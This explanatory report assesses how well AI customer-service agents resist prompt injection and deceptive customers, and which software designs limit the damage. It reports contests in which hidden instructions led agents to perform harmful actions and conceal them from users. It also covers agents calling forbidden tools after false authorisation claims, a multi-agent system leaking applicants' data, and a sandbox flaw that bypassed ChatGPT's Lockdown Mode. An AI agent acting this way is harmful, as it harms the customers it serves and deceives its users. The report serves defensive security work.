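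Gray Swan's next contest focused on hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also concealed it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

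The researchers then collected 2,679 of the successful attacks and tried them on every model. The success rate rose to 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 2.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The earlier rates describe people who are still looking for an attack that works, while these higher rates are closer to describing someone who starts with a collection of proven ones. The Instagram thieves no longer had to find their own attack once instructions were circulating on Telegram.

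Attacks that beat one company's model can also work on another's. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A company therefore cannot assume that an attack found on a competitor's assistant is harmless to its own, particularly if the competitor uses a stronger model.

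### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks, which gives a misleading result if real attackers adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, using attacks chosen and adjusted for each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce content its developer has prohibited. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority of the 12.

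Two of the defences add markers or reminders to the text the model reads. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a contest, and collectively they succeeded in every scenario.

These results show that an attacker can get past the defences, but not how much it costs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with large computing resources. A defence that fails this test could therefore still deter thieves who have to make a profit, unless one successful attack works on many accounts. The tests also provide little evidence about permission checks in ordinary software.

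### Whether the rates have fallen

Models have become harder to attack with hidden instructions. Dziemian and colleagues tried their collection of proven attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, and 16 percent succeeded, compared with 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model because the collection includes at most 369 attacks developed against the older one, but without them the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro would still be about 36 percent. A larger uncertainty is that nobody had yet adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro.

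Developers' own reports are consistent with this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on how the company tested the models, was published in September and describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external test of the same kind.

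The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A caller who pretends to have a manager's approval is making such a claim. A newer model can therefore be better at resisting hidden instructions and still be easier to deceive with a plausible lie.

Results for GPT-5.6 Sol show a similar difference. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI measured a success rate of about 0.05 percent for direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's instructions, and 3.77 percent for instructions hidden in other material. In the retail tests, the same model called a forbidden tool in 12.4 percent of conversations. The attackers and tasks differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But a dishonest customer can leave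 the rules in place and supply false facts that would make the request acceptable under them, and a model trained to reject foreign instructions may still believe those facts.

A trend is harder to establish for dishonest customers. In the table above, the three models from 2026 called forbidden tools at most about half as often as the three from 2025. But the older three are also the only ones with publicly downloadable weights, so the difference may come from their developers' training methods rather than their age. The 70 percent rate for GPT-4o in the airline test can't serve as a baseline either, because the attacker in that test had read the policy and the attacker in the retail test had not.

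### What more attempts achieve

An attacker who can start again has better odds than the rate for a single attempt suggests, though usually not as good as independent attempts would give:

| Test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline policy | 70% | 85% after 4 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, shop's authentication rule | 2.5% | 6.7% after 4 | 9.6% |
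| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The first two rows come from Nakash and colleagues. The third comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat in 2026, and gives the results without extra safeguards. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 percent.

Attack success rates grow more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others. In the airline tests, the agent resisted all four attempts in three of the 20 scenarios but often failed repeatedly in the others. If Claude Opus 4.6 had been equally vulnerable on every attempt, an attacker would have reached a 78.6 percent success rate after about eight attempts instead of 200. A company could test which requests its assistant reliably refuses and remove the tools behind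 the others.

Instructions to the model protect much less against repeated attempts than against a single one. Nakash and colleagues reminded the agents of the relevant rules before every reply, which made single attempts succeed less often. But within four attempts, the attacker still succeeded in more than 80 percent of the airline scenarios, averaged over the five models. In the 2026 contest, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

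The setting matters as much as persistence. In a restricted coding environment, the same Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

### People and AI agents in the same job

A company deciding whether to replace its help desk with an AI agent needs to know how the two compare, but none of these studies tested people as gatekeepers. Few experiments, if any, give human clerks and AI agents the same rules, tools and dishonest customers. Lawsuits and breach reports about help desks do not give a failure rate, so they cannot provide the comparison either.

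The rate at which clerks give way is missing, and it could change whether the clerk or the shop's assistant is easier to persuade. If a thief persuades the assistant 6 percent of the time, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.8 called forbidden tools, a clerk who gives way in 10 percent of calls would be easier to persuade than the assistant, and one who gives way in 2 percent would be harder.

Researchers could run the comparison by using the existing retail tests with clerks, including the written policy, working database and 17 attack scenarios. The tests also include honest customers with similar requests, which matter because a clerk or an agent could score perfectly against thieves by refusing everybody. Two differences would be hard to remove. Clerks who know they are in an experiment may be more suspicious than usual, and clerks at a real desk can warn each other about a caller, while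 an agent that starts each conversation afresh cannot.

### Why the rates do not fit straight into an attack graph

To replace the invented 30 percent chance of persuading its assistant with a measured rate, the shop would have to know which kind of attacker it faces. The rates above run from 0.05 to 95 percent, and much of that range comes from differences between the tests rather than between the models. For example, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 8.5 percent across all contest attempts but 45 percent for attacks that had already worked on some model.

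The attackers in these tests also have different advantages from real ones. In the 2026 contest, they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They add that the rates are unsuitable as measures of security in real use because effort was uneven across the models. The attackers were also not locked out after repeated failures, as they might be by a real company. But they could not respond to what the agent said, as a customer in a chat can.

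An average over many scenarios can hide the weakest link, because it gives every request equal weight while a thief can choose the one most likely to succeed. In the retail tests, the headline failure rate was zero when the customer tried to change who could collect an order, 75.9 percent when they tried to redirect a password-reset link, and 92.6 percent when they tried to change an account's recovery contact. The failures include cases where the agent was merely unhelpful, so these are not rates of account theft.

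Finally, the tests measure only one step of an attack route. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) provides 100 attack scripts for ten common service situations. Its stated aim is to measure how easily conversation pushes an agent across a policy boundary, not whether the attacker then compromises the tools. In most of the other tests, simulated tools carry out whatever the agent requests. At a real shop, a forbidden request may still have to pass a check that the model does not control, such as the one-time code.

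In the shop's earlier calculation, replacing the help desk with the assistant made accounts easier to steal if an attacker's chance of persuading the assistant was above 40 percent. If the chance was 10 percent or less, the assistant was as safe as a help desk with the code check. Published rates range from below 10 percent to above 40 percent, so the shop would have to measure the rate for its own assistant by attacking it with its actual rules, tools and limits in place.

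## Tests of designs that limit what the AI channel can do

A company is unlikely to measure an attack success rate of zero for its own assistant. Several designs therefore assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and they limit what attackers gain when that happens.

### Planning for a model that attackers can fool

David C argues that no product can remove prompt injection, so companies have to manage it as a lasting risk, mainly with safeguards in ordinary software. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the tools the company would give that stranger. OpenAI similarly advises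 that authorisation controls must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into a test that developers can apply to a design. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
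- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The attack works only if the assistant can read messages from untrusted senders, access private mail, and send messages to untrusted recipients. The developer can stop it by removing any one of these three properties. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision by a person or another reliable check.

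The online shop's assistant has all three, since it reads whatever strangers type, looks up accounts and changes them. Removing its ability to change accounts would not be enough, because its replies would still go to an outsider. Yuma's chatbot leaked delivery addresses just by answering questions. A customer-service channel therefore usually depends on the reliable check, which Meta's own account-recovery tool lacked.

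### Checking each request in ordinary software

Mellafe Zuvic, who found that common building kits do not check the values in a model's requests, also built ScopeGate, a program that does. It sits between the model and its tools and applies rules written by the operator. It refuses any request that uses a tool not on the operator's list, contains a value outside an approved set, such as an unknown payout account, or makes a payment above a limit. It also refuses a request if an error occurs during the check. The rules must never come from the model, because an attacker who controlled the model could then approve their own request.

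In one test, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker. LangChain's standard code carried it out, while ScopeGate refused the same request. In another, a language model attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the unauthorised requests it made. ScopeGate also allowed all ten requests in a test of legitimate use, but ten are too few to show how often it would block real customers.

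An early version of the check accepted a payment whose amount was a special value meaning "not a number", because the comparison with the limit did not reject it. The programmer corrected the comparison, and the flaw stayed fixed, unlike a weakness in a model.

A check can also make an agent more useful. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) added one to the simulated airline in τ²-Bench, whose booking software does not enforce the airline's cancellation rules. The check compared every proposed change with the rules and the database, and sent the agent an error message if it found a conflict. It blocked 33 changes in 24 conversations, including 14 cancellations that the rules did not allow. The share of conversations with a wrongful change fell by 19 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 30), and the share of tasks completed correctly rose by 15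 points (4 to 26).

The simulated customers did not adapt their requests to defeat the check. But rewording a request does not change what the database contains, so a customer who falsely claims to have bought insurance would still fail the check. The check is weaker if it relies on facts the agent can write. In the retail test with the damaged sofa, the agent itself recorded a technician's finding, and a check based on that record would have approved the replacement.

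Some rules depend on where information came from as well as on the request. Sending an email may be harmless if its contents come from a public document, but dangerous if the agent has read both a stranger's document and a confidential file. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a program that records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. It checks the action against rules written in Datalog, the logic language MulVAL uses for its attack graphs, and blocks any action the rules forbid.

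The team tested FORGE on *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment with 70 tools and 97 ordinary tasks, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. FORGE stopped attacks about as well as stricter controls on information flow, while letting agents complete substantially more tasks. It guarantees only that its rules are enforced, so it will allow a dangerous action if a rule permits it.

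### Running tools with the customer's permissions

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* concludes that, to avoid becoming a confused deputy, an agent should act with the user's permissions instead of its own. A thief who signs in to the shop and fools the assistant could then reach only the thief's own orders.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests a broker, a program that enforces this. The broker starts from the user's verified identity and issues a short-lived token that carries some or all of that user's permissions. If one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a new token, which can have fewer permissions but never more. Each token works only for the agent that received it. The broker checks the token before every tool call, without consulting a language model.

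The mechanism blocked four attacks that succeeded in an ordinary setup: a confused deputy attack, the reuse of a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra permissions, and the takeover of one agent in a chain. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works in the cases it was built for, but they do not measure how often it would stop attackers who look for other ways in. Binding tokens to one program could also have made the tokens stolen from Drift harder to use, unless the thieves had stolen the program's credentials too.

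The broker cannot correct a mistaken identity. ServiceNow's system identified an outsider as an administrator, so a broker that relied on it would have issued an administrator's token. Limiting the assistant to the customer's permissions does not fully protect the customer either. If the assistant reads a malicious product review while helping a signed-in customer, the reviewer may be able to misuse the customer's account. Willison and Bista's rule would prevent this by reducing the assistant's privileges to those of the reviewer, but the assistant could then not read reviews and change an order in the same session.

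### Counting attempts across channels

A single limit on attempts across all channels, like the shared count of guesses in the Intigriti example, stops a thief from getting more attempts by switching from chat to phone. But anyone can then lock a customer out by deliberately using up the attempts. The shop needs another way to let that customer back in, which thieves can use too.

Counting failed logins does not limit attacks hidden in reviews or emails. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker six rounds to improve a hidden instruction, with each version tried on several tasks. The attacker did not know which defence the agent used and learned only whether the attacks worked. When the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped every standard attack, but 28 percent of the adapted attacks got past it.

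To catch this kind of practice, the shop would have to count the tool calls that its software refuses. David C recommends recording failed calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and the failures can reveal it early. This works only if the shop has a check that refuses calls.

### Human approval

Meta accepts human approval when an agent needs all three properties, and Nagaraja and Bahsi recommend it as a last resort. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the user confirms every booking and payment. This can stop an attack from a web page, because the user is honest. It may not help in the shop's chat, where the person confirming a change may be the thief who asked for it.

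Someone else therefore has to approve the request. If the shop asks the account owner, using contact details already on file, the approval works like a second factor, but it fails for customers who have lost access to their phone and email. If the shop asks a clerk, it brings back part of the help desk and has to pay wages again, and the clerk can also be fooled by a convincing lie.

Approval can also become routine. If a clerk reviews 500 changes a day and one is fraudulent, approving all of them unread is correct 99.8 percent of the time. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm warnings blindly, though it does not estimate how often, and that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background. The shop could let software approve the changes that customers have confirmed with a one-time code. If that leaves ten requests, including the fraudulent one, the clerk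 has more reason to read each of them.

The clerk also needs facts that the attacker cannot alter, unlike the invented exchange in De Ceukelaire's refund case. A screen that shows the order and payment history directly from the database would be harder to fake than the assistant's summary.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to keep an attacker's text from determining any of the agent's actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. One language model, the planner, receives only this request and writes a short program to fetch the notes, summarise them and send the summary. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but cannot call tools.

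An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, the instruction never reaches the planner, and the program has no step that would carry it out. The interpreter can also apply rules before each tool call, for example to stop confidential data from going to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

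CaMeL protects an honest user from hostile text, but it trusts the user's own request. At the shop, it could stop hostile text in a product review from redirecting a customer's parcel. The shop would still need to check identity and permission, because CaMeL would not block a thief's request to change somebody else's email address.

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel tasks, along with Progent, which uses the user's request to decide which tool calls to allow. The attacks were the ones adapted over six rounds:

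| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | With Progent | Attacks succeeding, no defence | With CaMeL | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 63.2% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 73.7% | 8.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 57.9% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 78.9% | 16.5% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
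| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 63.2% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered agents' task completion rates by 25 to 51 percentage points. That drop seems especially hard to justify for Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted most attacks without CaMeL. But attackers with more time may succeed more often against the model, since contestants had found ways past stronger ones. CaMeL keeps hidden instructions out of the agent's plan no matter how an attacker words them.

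CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a set of professional tasks in which several agents work together. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are probably better at writing a complete program before they have seen the data.

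### When restrictions remove the useful functions

Progent's effect on task completion depends as much on the kind of task as on the model. It lowered completion by at most 11 percentage points in the table, but when Ma and colleagues tested it on a set of more open-ended tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the completion rate fell from 46.7 to 6.7 percent. On the shopping tasks in that set, the agent completed 35 percent without Progent and none with it, and 5 percent of the attacks still succeeded with Progent in place.

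A design called ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace that value to the user, did much better. The agent completed as many shopping tasks as before, and 4.4 percent of attacks succeeded. Several members of the AutoDojo team also designed ROPE, so a test by other researchers would be more convincing.

Some requests cannot be both safe and fully useful. If a user tells an agent to do everything on a list on a web page, the text of that page has to determine the actions, which these designs prevent. Many customer-service requests are easier to protect because the customer names both the action and the new value, as when asking a shop to change an address to a particular street.

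A company also can't assume that its own version of a design will work as well as the original. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the main ideas of CaMeL and Progent to agents that type commands into a computer, and tested them on five models. Neither adaptation clearly reduced successful attacks compared with no defence. The Progent adaptation also cut task completion by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. The researchers limit these conclusions to their own adaptations, which is reasonable because they did not rebuild all of CaMeL.

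### Gaps between protected agents

Protecting each agent separately does not necessarily protect a system of several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary. The researchers hid an instruction in the database, and the coordinating agent copied it into its message to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

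Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data to the next agent separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded across five models without CaMeL. Using CaMeL on each agent reduced this to 0.2 percent, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. However, the attacks were not adapted to the defence, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without one. The zero therefore supports the reasoning behind the design but doesn't measure how well it would withstand determined attackers.

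False information can also mislead an agent without adding any instruction. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer screen. The planner cannot look at the screen, so it writes a program with branches for what the agent might find there. The strongest models kept up to 57 percent of their usual performance. Attackers could still show the agent a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already had a branch for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks of the agent's program before it runs, but these cannot establish whether what the agent later sees is true.

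### The flaw in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

A restriction also fails if another part of the application offers a way round it. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits the requests ChatGPT can send to other computers. This gives attackers fewer ways to use an injected instruction to obtain a user's data. The setting follows the reasoning of the Rule of Two, since it restricts external communication without requiring the model to recognise every attack.

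The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports how the security company Check Point got past ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can preview a web page inside a conversation. The preview runs in a sandbox, a restricted area meant to keep the page away from the user's data and to block outside connections. But the sandbox handled pop-up windows incorrectly, so content in a window opened from the preview could escape the restrictions. An attacker could use this to steal messages from the chat, and in the desktop application the user did not have to click anything.

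OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point published it in November. A week earlier, another company, Parameter Labs, had described a different flaw in the same preview feature. That flaw let an attacker take over a victim's account if the victim opened a shared conversation and clicked on the preview.

In an attack graph, Lockdown Mode blocked some routes out of the conversation, but the preview was a parallel route that stayed open. Check Point concluded that AI controls depend on the software around them. It sells security products and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is sound here because a better-behaved model would not have fixed the sandbox. Lockdown Mode still restricted any attacker who did not know about the preview, so the flaw doesn't show that the mode was useless.

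### Evidence from real companies

All the measured results above come from tests on simulated systems. The tests compared the same assistant with and without a particular control. None followed a real company before and after it opened an AI channel, so they do not show that such a channel reduced account takeovers, fraud or abuse by employees.

Companies that sell or run AI systems do make such claims. In March 2026, for example, Meta announced that its AI could prevent account takeovers. Its later count of 20,225 people covers only takeovers through the support tool, so it cannot show whether takeovers by other methods rose or fell in the same period. A company that replaces support staff with an assistant may also say that abuse by employees has fallen, but to show this it would have to count misuse by its remaining staff and contractors too.

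A large company could measure the effect on account takeovers by randomly assigning accounts to three groups: one with the old help desk, one with the same desk and a stricter identity check, and one with the AI assistant and that stricter check. It would count takeovers through every channel, because thieves might move from one to another. If thieves normally take over one account in 1,000 each year, the company would need about 47,000 accounts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to half that rate. A small shop has too few customers for this, but a supplier whose assistant serves many shops could combine their results.
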